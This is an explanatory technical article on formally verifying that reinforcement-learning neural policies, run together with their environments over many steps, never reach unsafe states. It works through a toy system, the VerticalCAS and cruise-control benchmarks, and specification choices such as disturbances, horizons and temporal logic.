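# Verifying reinforcement learning policies over many steps: can any run of the policy and its environment reach an unsafe state?

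## The policy, the environment and the runs they produce together

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts it so that later actions earn more reward. The result is a policy, which is a function, now usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. Multi-step verification tries to prove mathematically that a trained policy never brings the thing it controls into a dangerous state, either for a stated number of steps or forever. The proof has to cover the environment as well as the policy. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe multi-step verification as a shift from the policy in isolation to the policy and its environment as one system. They contrast it with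 step-wise verification, which checks single decisions.

### Two functions in a loop

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) uses cruise control as its example. Two cars drive in a straight line, the front one at a constant 28 metres per second. The policy controls the car behind, and at every step it makes that car either speed up or slow down.

The *state* is everything needed to work out what happens next, which here is the position, speed and acceleration of both cars. The policy receives only an *observation*, which consists of the gap between the cars and the speed of its own car, each slightly off because sensors are imperfect. Its *action* is to accelerate or brake. The *environment* is whatever the policy acts on, and in a proof it is a rule f that gives the next state from the current state and the action. The *initial set* contains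 the states in which a run may start. The *unsafe set* contains the states that no run may enter, here those where the rear car has caught up with the front one.

A *disturbance* is a bounded influence that the policy does not choose. Bacci and colleagues allow for two, one added to the state and one to the observation.

Each action changes the state, the new state determines the next observation, and that observation determines the next action. Policy and environment coupled in this way form the *closed-loop system*. Other names are in circulation: Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, list "neural feedback loop" and "neural network control system" before settling on "neural feedback system". If the policy π observes the full state and nothing disturbs it, the two functions collapse into a single one-step map:

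g(x) = f(x, π(x))

Applying g repeatedly to a starting state produces exactly one *trajectory*, or run. If a disturbance w acts on the state, the next state is g(x) + w, and since w may take many values, each state has a set of possible successors. Noise on the observation is harder to analyze because it passes through the network before it affects the state.

Some policies have memory, so their actions depend on the whole history of observations, which the network summarises in a vector of internal numbers. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) record this vector in the run along with the state of the environment, so the concepts above still apply.

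The *horizon* is the number of steps that a guarantee covers. For example, in a cruise-control problem from ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition between verification tools, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*) ask whether the rear car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the front car suddenly slows down. The network acts every tenth of a second, so the horizon is 50 decisions. A horizon can also be unlimited, which makes the guarantee much harder to prove.

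Most of the networks in this literature are ReLU networks. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each hidden layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds fixed constants and applies ReLU to every result. The output layer usually omits the ReLU. If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, the network has one output per action and the policy takes the action with the largest output. Bacci and colleagues used two hidden layers of 64 units each for cruise control. A hidden unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise, and as long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear function. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and many verification methods depend on that.

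### A system small enough to follow by hand

A much smaller system will serve as the running example. Its state is a single number x, which the policy observes exactly.

- Policy: u = −0.5 · ReLU(x)
- Next state: x + u + w
- Initial set: every x from −1 to 1
- Unsafe set: every x of −2 or less
- Disturbance: in one version w is always zero; in the other it may be anything in [−0.1, 0.1], with a fresh value at every step

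The one-step map is g(x) = x − 0.5 · ReLU(x). It halves a positive state and leaves a negative one where it is.

If the version with the disturbance starts at x = 1 and w is −0.1 at every step, the policy first outputs −0.5, and the next state is 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. At 0.4 the policy outputs −0.2 and the state becomes 0.1. At 0.1 it outputs −0.05 and the state becomes −0.05. The state is now negative, so the policy outputs zero and the disturbance alone moves the state to −0.15, −0.25, −0.35 and so on. The state is −1.95 at step 22 and reaches −2.05, which is unsafe, at step 23.

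A run that starts at −1 gets there sooner, reaching exactly −2 at step ten. No run is faster, because g never takes a positive state below zero and never lowers a negative one, so the lowest possible state falls by at most 0.1 per step. A safety guarantee for this system therefore holds over nine steps but not over ten. Without the disturbance, no run reaches an unsafe state. The run from 1 goes 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and keeps shrinking towards zero, while the run from −1 stays at −1.

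### The safety question

Write X₀ for the initial set, U for the unsafe set, W for the set of permitted disturbances and T for the horizon. The closed-loop system is safe if

for every x₀ in X₀, every choice of w₀, w₁, w₂, … in W, and every step t from 0 to T: xₜ is not in U

where xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ) + wₜ. For an unlimited horizon, t runs over all whole numbers. Every quantifier here is a "for every", so a single bad combination of start, disturbances and step is enough to refute the claim. The formula also says nothing about whether the policy is any good at its job. Bacci and colleagues point out that a car that always brakes is trivially safe.

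Simulating many runs can find a bad combination, but it can also miss one, because there are infinitely many combinations and the dangerous ones may be rare. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated 5,000 random runs of a small system with four modes of behaviour, and only six runs entered one particular mode. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

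Verification gets around this by moving whole sets of states at once. The *reachable set* Rₜ contains every state that some run can be in at step t. It starts as R₀ = X₀ and grows by the rule

Rₜ₊₁ = { g(x) + w : x in Rₜ, w in W }

A state belongs to Rₜ exactly when some run passes through it at step t. This holds at step 0 by definition, and each application of the rule carries it one step further. So "some run is unsafe at step t" and "Rₜ and U have a state in common" are the same statement, and the safety question becomes

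Rₜ ∩ U = ∅ for every t from 0 to T

Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, explains the step from runs to sets as a change in the order in which runs are explored. A simulator follows one run to its end and then begins another. The set-based method advances all runs together, one step at a time, which has the effect of an exhaustive simulation. In the running example without disturbance, R₁ is the interval [−1, 0.5] and R₂ is [−1, 0.25]. For a finite horizon T, this replaces a condition on infinitely many runs with T + 1 checks on sets, and the remaining difficulty is computing those sets.

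### Bounds or probabilities

The formula lets the disturbance take any value in W at any moment, without assigning probabilities to the values. Computer scientists call such an environment non-deterministic. In a stochastic environment, each value has a probability, so one can ask how likely an unsafe run is.

Whether w is non-deterministic or random can change the answer. If w is non-deterministic, the running example is unsafe at horizon ten, because a run of ten disturbances of exactly −0.1 is permitted. If w is uniformly random between −0.1 and 0.1, that run has probability zero, and no other run reaches −2 within ten steps. Whether that run matters depends on the source of the disturbance, since an attacker could well choose −0.1 ten times in a row but sensor noise would not produce that sequence.

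Projects often use both views. Bacci and colleagues put probability distributions on the starting states and disturbances to train their policies, since reinforcement learning needs something to sample from. For verification, they drop the distributions and keep only the sets of possible values. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes an adversary that freely picks disturbances to cause a failure, but each choice has a probability density, which indicates how likely the failure is. Unless a probability is stated, "safe" here means safe for every permitted disturbance.

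### Verified, falsified, unknown

Exact reachable sets usually take too much computation to find, so most methods compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains the whole reachable set and perhaps more. In the running example without disturbance, x lies in [−1, 1] over the initial set and the policy's output u lies in [−0.5, 0]. Adding the two ranges puts the next state in [−1.5, 1], but the true set is [−1, 0.5]. The addition ignores that u is −0.5 only when x is 1, so it includes combinations of x and u that never occur.

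If an over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the smaller true set inside it, so the proof succeeds. If it does contain an unsafe state, the system may or may not be safe. For example, one more round of the same addition gives [−2, 1], which includes the unsafe state −2, although no run of this system goes below −1. This kind of apparent violation is called a *spurious counterexample*.

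A verifier can therefore return three verdicts. *Verified* means that it has proved that no run within the horizon is unsafe. *Falsified* means that it has found a real run that ends in the unsafe set, such as the 23-step run above. *Unknown* means that it has done neither. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give a medical example of *verified* and *unknown*, using two settings of an automated insulin pump. For one setting, the computed sets prove that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For the other, the same analysis cannot establish the bound. That setting may be dangerous, or the computed sets may be too large.

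An over-approximation cannot by itself produce a real failing run, so many tools search for one separately. The team behind CORA, one of the tools in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report on, starts with random simulations for most of the problems. If a simulated run looks unsafe, the team checks it again with set-based analysis, because ordinary numerical simulation is not rigorous. If no run looks unsafe, the team tries to prove that the system is safe.

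A verification method is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that prints "unknown" for every input is sound, but completeness takes computing time. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a common way to achieve completeness for neural networks. The method starts with bounds that are sound but too loose to give a definite answer, then divides the problem into smaller pieces until it verifies every piece or finds a counterexample in one. Soundness and completeness both refer to the mathematical model, so a sound method can still prove something false about a real car if f describes the car badly.

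### Where the question comes from

The question is older than neural policies. Maler traces it to the verification of programs and digital hardware, where one asks whether some sequence of inputs can drive a machine into a forbidden state. According to Chen and Sankaranarayanan, computer scientists and control engineers began the formal study of hybrid systems in the early 1990s. These systems combine continuous motion with discrete switching, as a thermostat and a heated room do. Even for hybrid systems with very simple motion, three state variables are enough to make the reachability question undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance. This is one reason over-approximations and procedures that may never finish are common in the field.

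In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) studied which states can be reached when a ReLU network acts as the policy in a loop with its environment. They knew of no earlier method that could give guarantees for such a loop, since network verifiers at the time checked only the network's output. Their procedure is sound and complete for a fixed number of steps if linear constraints can describe the environment. For an arbitrary number of steps, it is sound but may not terminate. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) allowed the environment to be non-deterministic and proved that reachability is then undecidable in general.

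That result rules out a method that works for every system, but proofs for particular systems can still be possible. In 2021 Bacci and colleagues presented the first method for verifying neural policies over an unlimited horizon and used it on a bouncing ball, cruise control and a cart balancing a pole. Hosseini and colleagues extended unlimited-horizon proofs to several policies with memory acting in one environment. Size is still the main difficulty. In September 2026 Akinwande and colleagues wrote that the best solvers do not yet handle the networks and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

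## Why checking single decisions does not establish a safe run

Verifying a policy network on its own is much easier than verifying it together with its environment, and many more tools can do it. But this only proves a property of single decisions, and a run can end in the unsafe set even if every decision in it has that property.

### What a step-wise check proves

Marzari and colleagues define a step-wise problem by a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The verifier must decide whether any input in X produces an output in Y. In their example, a robot with a laser range finder can go forward, left or right, and an obstacle stands directly ahead. X contains every sensor reading close to the nominal one, to allow for noise. Y contains the outputs in which "forward" has the highest score. If no input in X produces an output in Y, the robot will not choose to drive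 into the obstacle at that moment.

One way to decide this is to search X for a bad input. Another is to compute an over-approximation F of the outputs that the network can produce on X. The decision is then safe if

F ∩ Y = ∅

If F and Y overlap only partly, the verdict is unknown. If F lies entirely inside Y, every input in X gives a forbidden output and the property is false. The survey's formal definition for bounding methods includes only this last condition, which it uses as the criterion for a violation. Not meeting the criterion is no evidence of safety, because a single bad input among thousands of good ones makes the property false while leaving most of F outside Y.

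In the running example, let X be the states from −2 to 0 and Y be all outputs below zero, which push the state down. ReLU(x) is zero throughout X, so F contains only the number 0 and does not overlap Y. The policy therefore never pushes a state in X down. The proof does not use the next-state rule or the disturbance.

Checking single decisions is practical because it leaves out the environment. Nobody has to model how the environment responds, and a verifier built for image classifiers can also check a policy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,618 problem instances, with networks of up to 138 million parameters. The tools read networks and properties in standard file formats. Each property file describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input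 fits that description. A tool earns ten points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for a wrong one.

The closed-loop competition is much smaller. Sasaki and colleagues report four tools and 12 benchmarks in 2026, and none of the networks had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. According to Akinwande and colleagues, closed-loop tools, unlike network verifiers, must choose how to analyze a network together with the dynamics. They can represent the network with the same mathematical objects that control engineers use for the dynamics, which limits how well they can analyze the network. Or they can analyze the network and the dynamics separately, but then they have to combine two different kinds of description.

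The taxonomy in the survey by Marzari and colleagues has the same imbalance. It sorts methods by time scope (step-wise or multi-step), by whether the guarantee is formal or probabilistic, and by how strong the guarantee is. Only three entries in its main table are multi-step. The accompanying text describes a wider range of multi-step methods:

- pushing sets of states through the closed loop
- checking formulas about the order of events along a run
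- finding certificates, which are functions of the state that prove a claim about whole runs
- estimating the probability that a run violates a property

The labels describe how people use a tool more than what it can do. For instance, the table lists NNV as step-wise, although its developers also apply it to closed-loop systems.

The survey also lists the lack of standard benchmarks as an open problem for multi-step methods. This slightly overstates the problem, since ARCH-COMP kept its 12 benchmarks from 2025 to 2026 so that people could compare results between the two years. But the competition still specifies its properties in plain text, and only two benchmark descriptions, those for spacecraft docking and robot navigation, mention networks trained by reinforcement learning.

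### Good decisions in an unsafe run

With the disturbance, the running example has a run that starts at −1 and reaches −2 at step ten. The policy outputs zero at every step, while the disturbance moves the state a tenth closer to −2 each time. All ten decisions satisfy the step-wise property, and the proof of that property is still correct, but the check does not include the disturbance.

A stricter property on single decisions can still allow an unsafe run. Suppose an engineer requires the policy to push up by at least 0.05 whenever x is negative, and retrains it until a verifier confirms that it does. A policy that pushes up by exactly 0.05 satisfies this property, but the state can still fall by 0.05 per step and reach −2 in 20 steps. The push must be no smaller than the worst disturbance, at least near the unsafe set, and the engineer cannot work out that minimum from the network alone.

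It can also be hard to tell which decision was wrong. A driver who brakes as hard as possible one metre from the car in front is doing the right thing, but made a mistake earlier. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) notes that correcting an unsafe policy may require changing a decision several steps before the violation. The repair also has to account for everything that happens after the changed decision.

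Step-wise checks can also report violations that no run can reach. Suppose the rule forbids pushing x down by more than 0.5 in one step, and a verifier checks every x from −2 to 2. It reports a violation at x = 2, where the policy outputs −1. But no run reaches 2. Runs start at 1 or below, a positive state x moves to at most 0.5x + 0.1, and a state at or below zero moves to at most 0.1, so the state never exceeds 0.6 after the first step.

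This counterexample is not spurious, because the network does output −1 at that input. It disproves the step-wise property but does not show whether the system is safe. Shrinking X to the states that runs actually visit would remove the false alarm, but finding those states requires the next-state rule and the disturbance, so it is already a multi-step problem.

### The same networks with two different pilots

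VerticalCAS, an aircraft benchmark from ARCH-COMP, shows how much the safety verdict can depend on the environment. One aircraft, the ownship, carries a collision avoidance system, and another, the intruder, flies level towards it. Every second the system gives the ownship's pilot one of nine advisories, such as "clear of conflict", "do not descend" or "climb at least 1500 feet per minute". Sasaki and colleagues print these rates in feet per second, but the correct unit is feet per minute, as in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026).

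The policy consists of nine ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each has five hidden layers of 20 units. A network receives three numbers:

- h, the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, in feet
- v, the ownship's climb rate, in feet per second
- τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally

It gives a score to each of the nine advisories, and the highest score decides the next one. The pilot belongs to the environment.

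A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, τ is 25 and the previous advisory is "clear of conflict". The ownship is descending towards the intruder, with a climb rate of −19.5, −22.5, −25.5 or −28.5. The property requires a vertical gap of more than 100 feet after each of the next ten steps. Since τ is still 15 after the last step, a violation means that the gap has shrunk to 100 feet or less with at least 15 seconds left, which is not in itself a near mid-air collision.

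An advisory does not fix the pilot's acceleration a exactly. If the advisory is "do not descend" or "climb at least 1500 feet per minute" and the aircraft does not yet comply, a may be g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is 32.2 feet per second squared. JuliaReach's *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)*, a worked example from the developers of one of the competing tools, gives the state one second later:

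h′ = h − v − a/2

v′ = v + a

The full benchmark lets the pilot choose any permitted acceleration at every step. Some tools cannot handle all those choices efficiently, so the competition also allows two simplified pilots. One always picks the middle acceleration. The other always picks the worst, meaning the one that takes the ownship closer to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach analyzed all eight combinations of pilot and climb rate and reached the same verdicts:

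| Starting climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | verified (108.8 ft) | verified (106.1 ft) |
| −22.5 | verified (102.8 ft) | falsified (97.7 ft) |
| −25.5 | falsified (94.8 ft) | falsified (88.7 ft) |
| −28.5 | falsified (85.8 ft) | falsified (79.4 ft) |

The figures in parentheses are the smallest vertical gaps the two equations give if the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder. The calculation assumes that the networks keep issuing one of the two advisories just mentioned until the descent stops. Sasaki and colleagues do not list the advisories, but this assumption reproduces all eight verdicts.

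At −22.5, the verdict depends on the pilot's acceleration. With the middle acceleration, the gap shrinks from 129 feet to 111.2 and then 102.8 before growing again. With the worst acceleration, it shrinks to 110.5, 100.1 and 97.7. The networks and the starting states are the same in both cases, so safety here depends on the pilot as well as the networks. A step-wise check of the networks would return the same answer for both pilots because it does not model the pilot.

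The table also shows that the networks fail the full benchmark property at three of the four climb rates, because the worst acceleration is always one of the pilot's permitted choices. The −19.5 case is less clear, because a pilot who mixes responses could reach states where the networks issue different advisories, and the two proofs do not cover those runs. Akintunde and colleagues developed a method that follows every possible response up to a fixed number of steps, and tested it on a variant of VerticalCAS.

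*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), which describes the design of VerticalCAS, gives the pilot's average acceleration a probability of 0.5 and each of the two extremes 0.25, so a weak response is not unusual. If the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder with a climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, and the advisories are as assumed above, two weak responses at the start bring the gap below 100 feet whatever the pilot does next. Under the design model, the probability of two weak responses at the start is 1 in 16.

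Step-wise verification is still useful within these proofs. At every step, CROWN-Reach bounds the networks' scores over the whole current set of states and verifies that only one advisory can score highest before moving the set forward. JuliaReach's published script for the middle pilot skips this check and takes the advisory with the largest upper bound. Its verdicts agree with those of the other two tools, but its two "verified" results depend on the unchecked assumption that no other advisory could score highest.

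### Analyzing the network first and adding the environment later

Bacci and colleagues compared their method with one that analyzes the network once, in isolation, and combines the result with the dynamics afterwards. For each action, this alternative computed the ranges of observations in which the network might choose it. It then replaced the network with these ranges, so that an action was available whenever the observation fell within its ranges. On every instance, the alternative either ran out of time or produced a set of states that included unsafe ones, which is inconclusive. Bacci and colleagues' own method, which puts the network and the dynamics into one optimization problem, proved safety in 43 of 67 cases.

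The paper does not analyze the failures, but recording a separate range for each variable discards how the variables relate. In cruise control, whether to brake depends on the gap and the speed together, because a gap that is safe at low speed can be dangerous at high speed. Suppose the network accelerates at a gap of 10 metres when the car is slow and at a gap of 50 metres when it is fast. The ranges for "accelerate" then include a gap of 10 metres at the high speed, where the real network would brake. The simplified system can accelerate there and crash.

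This comparison does not show that separate analysis always fails, because it used a method that the authors themselves call naive and the goal was a proof for unlimited time. CROWN-Reach also analyzes the network and the dynamics with different techniques, and it verified most of its reported ARCH-COMP instances. Instead of passing on only a range of outputs, it encloses the network's output between linear functions of the input, which preserves roughly which action goes with which state for the later calculation. It also repeats the network analysis at every step for the states possible at that step.

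### When one step is enough

A one-step check can prove safety for all time if the forbidden outputs come from the right place. In the running example, let S be the set of all x ≥ −1. It contains every starting state and no unsafe one. Now forbid any action that could take the state out of S. With the disturbance, the lowest possible next state is x + u − 0.1, so the forbidden actions are those with

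u < −0.9 − x

At x = −1 the policy would have to push up by at least 0.1, but it outputs zero, so the check fails at the first decision of the run that reaches −2 ten steps later.

Without the disturbance, the forbidden actions are those with u < −1 − x. For x from −1 to 0, the policy outputs zero, which is allowed because −1 − x is never positive there. For positive x, it outputs −0.5x, which is always greater than −1 − x. The policy therefore passes the check, so every step that begins in S ends in S. Since runs start in S, no run ever leaves it. This makes S an *invariant*, and one check of the network covers runs of any length. The check still depends on the environment, because the next-state rule determined which actions to forbid.

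*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns this idea into a general method. It begins with a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state, and a proof that any controller obeying the rule is safe forever. The proof supplies an invariant, and a network verifier searches for a state inside it where the network's action falls outside the envelope. If there is none, the safety proof also applies to the network. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, points out that network verifiers alone cannot establish safety over time and cites this work as a way to connect the two.

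Teuber and colleagues tested the method on a larger version of the VerticalCAS networks, with six hidden layers of 45 units each. They reused an existing envelope for collision avoidance and assumed that the intruder flies level. Of the eight networks they checked, only the two for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. In one failure, the previous advisory was to climb, the network reversed it to a descent, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later.

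In general, a failed check of this kind means only that the safety proof no longer applies. The envelope may forbid harmless actions, and the failure may occur in a state that no run visits. For the two networks that passed, the safety result covers only level intruders and advisories other than "clear of conflict". The team found counterexamples for these networks too when it tried intruders that climb or descend.

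The method also needs an envelope already proved safe, which many systems don't have. The conditions from such a proof usually contain products and powers of the state variables, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues had to build a second tool to break the conditions into linear pieces. For the collision avoidance networks, a simple expansion could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while their tool produced about 19,000.

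## Writing the verification problem: dynamics, starting states, unsafe states and horizon

Running a verifier requires a mathematical description of the closed-loop system and the property to check. Two teams can describe the same pendulum slightly differently and correctly reach opposite verdicts, so readers need to know which description a result is based on to interpret it.

### The parts of a specification

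In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues compute the next state as

x′ = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

F(x) is how fast the state changes without control, u(x) is the policy's action, and B selects the state variables that the action drives. The disturbance ε comes from a fixed set, and δ is the step length in seconds. The running example fits this form with F = 0, B = 1, δ = 1 and ε in [−0.1, 0.1]. An initial set, a number of steps, an unsafe set and a goal set complete the specification.

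This form has no separate observation function. Any calculation between the state and the network's input, such as subtracting one car's position from the other's, becomes part of u. Hosseini and colleagues keep the observation function separate, which makes it easier to see which parts of the state are hidden from the policy. In their cart-and-pole problem, the policy receives the cart's position and the pole's angle but neither velocity. A policy without memory would therefore act the same way whether an upright pole is still or falling.

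The network's output may also need scaling before it becomes an action. One example is TORA, an ARCH-COMP benchmark in which a weight rotating inside a cart has to control the cart's swing on a spring. For the benchmark's sigmoid network, Sasaki and colleagues multiply the output by 11, while Akinwande and colleagues multiply it by 22 and subtract 11. The two rules give the same action only when the output is 1.

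A disturbance needs a bound and a rule for how it may change during a run. The unicycle benchmark, a simple model of a car, allows an error of up to 0.0001 in the acceleration. The JuliaReach team treats this error as an unknown constant, which leaves out errors that change sign during a run. Assuming a constant disturbance would make no difference in the running example, because the fastest unsafe run has w = −0.1 at every step. It could matter for a cart on a spring, where pushes in time with the swing make it grow, unlike a constant push.

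A reported result sometimes covers a smaller initial set than the benchmark specifies. CORA's "verified" entry for balancing a pole on a cart covers 40% of the original width in each of four variables, or 2.6% of the volume. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor benchmark with the full initial set, but it succeeded with one a hundredth as wide in six variables.

The shape of the unsafe set can make verification difficult. In the spacecraft docking benchmark, the speed limit rises with distance from the target, and the formula contains square roots of sums of squares. No tool in the 2026 competition verified the benchmark for the full initial set, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear formula. The initial set may contribute equally. Its fastest and closest states have a speed of 0.396 where the limit is 0.403, and JuliaReach verified the same formula after halving the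 range of starting velocities.

### An attacker who alters the observations

Suppose an attacker can change what the policy observes, but by no more than a fixed amount e. The policy then receives x + d instead of x, where d may take any value in [−e, e] and may change at every step. In the running example without a disturbance on the state, the next state becomes

x′ = x − 0.5 · ReLU(x + d)

The policy acts on the false reading, but the action changes the true state. The problem does not specify how the attacker chooses d. Any strategy, even one that uses the network's weights and the true state, produces a sequence of values in [−e, e], so a proof that holds for all such sequences covers every strategy.

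The worst choice for this policy is always d = e, since a higher reading makes it push down harder. With e = 0.1, a true state of 0 reads as 0.1, and the policy pushes it to −0.05. That reads as 0.05, so the next state is −0.075, and later states approach −0.1. At or below −0.1, the altered reading is zero or less, so the policy stops pushing. The system is therefore safe forever, whereas a disturbance of the same size on the state makes it unsafe at step ten. To reach −2, the attacker needs e greater than 2. With e = 2.5, a run from −1 goes to −1.75 and then −2.125.

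Hosseini and colleagues use a fixed observation function, which leaves no obvious place for d. One can add d to the state as an extra variable and let the environment choose a new value for it at every step. The guarantee covers only attackers who keep d within its bound, not those who can replace the whole reading.

### The cruise-control benchmark in full

In ARCH-COMP's adaptive cruise control benchmark, each car has a position, a speed and an acceleration. Position changes at a rate equal to the speed, and speed changes at a rate equal to the acceleration. The acceleration itself changes at the rate

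−2 · acceleration + 2 · command − 0.0001 · speed²

The first two terms pull the acceleration towards the commanded value, and the last is air drag. With distances in metres and times in seconds, the rest of the specification is:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Front car at the start | position 90 to 110, speed 32 to 32.2, acceleration 0 |
| Rear car at the start | position 10 to 11, speed 30 to 30.2, acceleration 0 |
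| Front car's command | −2 throughout |
| Rear car's command | the network's output, updated every 0.1 s |
| Network's inputs | set speed (30), time gap (1.4), own speed, distance to the front car, difference in speed |
| Disturbances | none |
| Safe states | distance of at least 10 + 1.4 × the rear car's speed |
| Horizon | 5 s |

Sasaki and colleagues say the aim is to check for a collision, but their formula is much stricter. The required distance at the start is about 52 metres, so the rear car can violate the property while it is still far from hitting anything.

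All four tools verify this benchmark, but the proof gives little evidence that the network drives well, because a policy that ignores the front car and always outputs zero would also satisfy the property. In the worst starting state, the cars are 79 metres apart. By the equations above, they are still about 67 metres apart after five seconds, when the required distance is 52 metres. The policy breaks the distance rule shortly before seven seconds, so a seven-second horizon would have ruled it out.

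### Reaching a goal and staying in bounds

A *reach* property requires every run to enter a goal set G within the horizon. The unicycle, for instance, has ten seconds to reach a small region around the origin with almost no speed left. Without disturbances, the condition is

for every x₀ in X₀ there is a step t from 0 to T with xₜ in G

Different runs may enter the goal G at different steps. Akinwande and colleagues' proof condition is stricter, since it requires the whole computed set to lie inside G at a single step. In the undisturbed version of the running example, let runs start anywhere from 0.5 to 1 and let G be [0.2, 0.4]. Every run reaches G, at step one for starts up to 0.8 and at step two for the others. But the reachable set is [0.25, 0.5] at step one and [0.125, 0.25] at step two, neither of which fits inside G, and it only moves further down after that. Even exact reachable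 sets would therefore fail this test, and the verdict would be unknown.

A *reach-avoid* property adds an unsafe set. In the navigation benchmark, a robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must be close to the origin after six seconds without entering a square obstacle on the way. Akinwande and colleagues' formula requires only that the robot be in the goal at some step within the six seconds, so a robot that passes through the goal and drives away would also satisfy it.

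Other properties apply only during part of a run. In the single pendulum benchmark, from 0.5 to 1 second after the start (steps 10 to 20, at 0.05 seconds per step), the pendulum's angle from upright must stay between 0 and 1 radian. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, express this as avoiding an unsafe set that depends on the step. The set is empty before step 10 and contains every angle outside the range from step 10 onward. The definition by Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, uses the same unsafe set at every step, so expressing this property would require adding a clock to the state.

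### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a notation for properties of this kind and for combinations of them. A formula starts from statements about single states and joins them with "and", "or", "not" and operators about time, including □ ("always") and ♦ ("eventually"). In Hosseini and colleagues' version, the statements about single states are linear inequalities. Two of their properties translate as follows:

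- The pole always stays within ε of upright and the cart within 1 of the centre: □(|θ| ≤ ε and |x| ≤ 1)
- The pendulum eventually comes within ε of its highest point: ♦(y ≥ 1 − ε)

The printed formula for the first property has θ ≤ ε without the absolute value, so a pole that falls to the negative side satisfies it. This is probably a misprint, but a verifier given it would prove the wrong property.

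The order of the operators matters. ♦□φ means a run reaches φ and remains there, while □♦φ means it keeps returning to φ. The first implies the second. In an experiment with several agents, Hosseini and colleagues report that a time-limited form of the first holds but the matching form of the second fails. This is impossible, so they probably swapped the two formulas.

A standard way to check a formula is to translate it into an automaton, a finite machine that reads a run one state at a time and records how much of the formula the run has fulfilled so far. For "visit region A, then region B", the automaton needs three states: waiting for A, waiting for B, and done. The verifier then has to explore pairs of system states and automaton states. If two runs are both at x = 0.2 but only one has visited A, the verifier has to track them separately because they have different parts of the formula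 left to fulfill. One set of system states can become three, and a set that lies partly in A has to be split at the edge of A. The number of automaton states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

Hosseini and colleagues avoid the automaton when the horizon is finite. They rewrite "φ within three steps" as "φ after one step, or after two, or after three", which leaves only inequalities at particular steps.

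### Holding the action between readings

A pendulum moves continuously, but a digital policy reads its state only at intervals. In most ARCH-COMP benchmarks, the actuator holds each action until the next reading, which is called a zero-order hold. Immrax, one of the four tools, supports only continuous feedback, where the action responds to the state at every instant.

In the running example, let a step last one second and let u be the rate at which x changes. With a zero-order hold, the policy reads the state once a second, and a run from 1 reaches 0.5 after one second, as before. With continuous feedback, the push weakens as x shrinks, so the run reaches only e^(−0.5), about 0.61, in that time. A property that requires x to be at most 0.55 from one second onwards therefore holds with the zero-order hold and fails with continuous feedback. But if the policy reads the state only every six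 seconds, it holds −0.5 the whole time and takes the run from 1 to −2, which is unsafe.

The single pendulum has also been both verified and falsified. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verify it with the action held for 0.05 seconds at a time. The immrax team reports it as falsified because, under continuous feedback, a simulated run from the upper corner of the initial set does not get below 1 radian within half a second. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the type of feedback but do not analyze the mechanism. One possible mechanism is a weakening push, as in the running example.

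The way a tool encodes the same timing can also affect the result. *Verse*, a tool for systems that switch between modes, can treat a policy that acts 100 times a second as part of the continuous motion or as a separate switch at every reading. In a test in *Verse* (2026), the second encoding was 16 times slower and gave a much looser result, which could change the verdict on a safe system from "verified" to "unknown".

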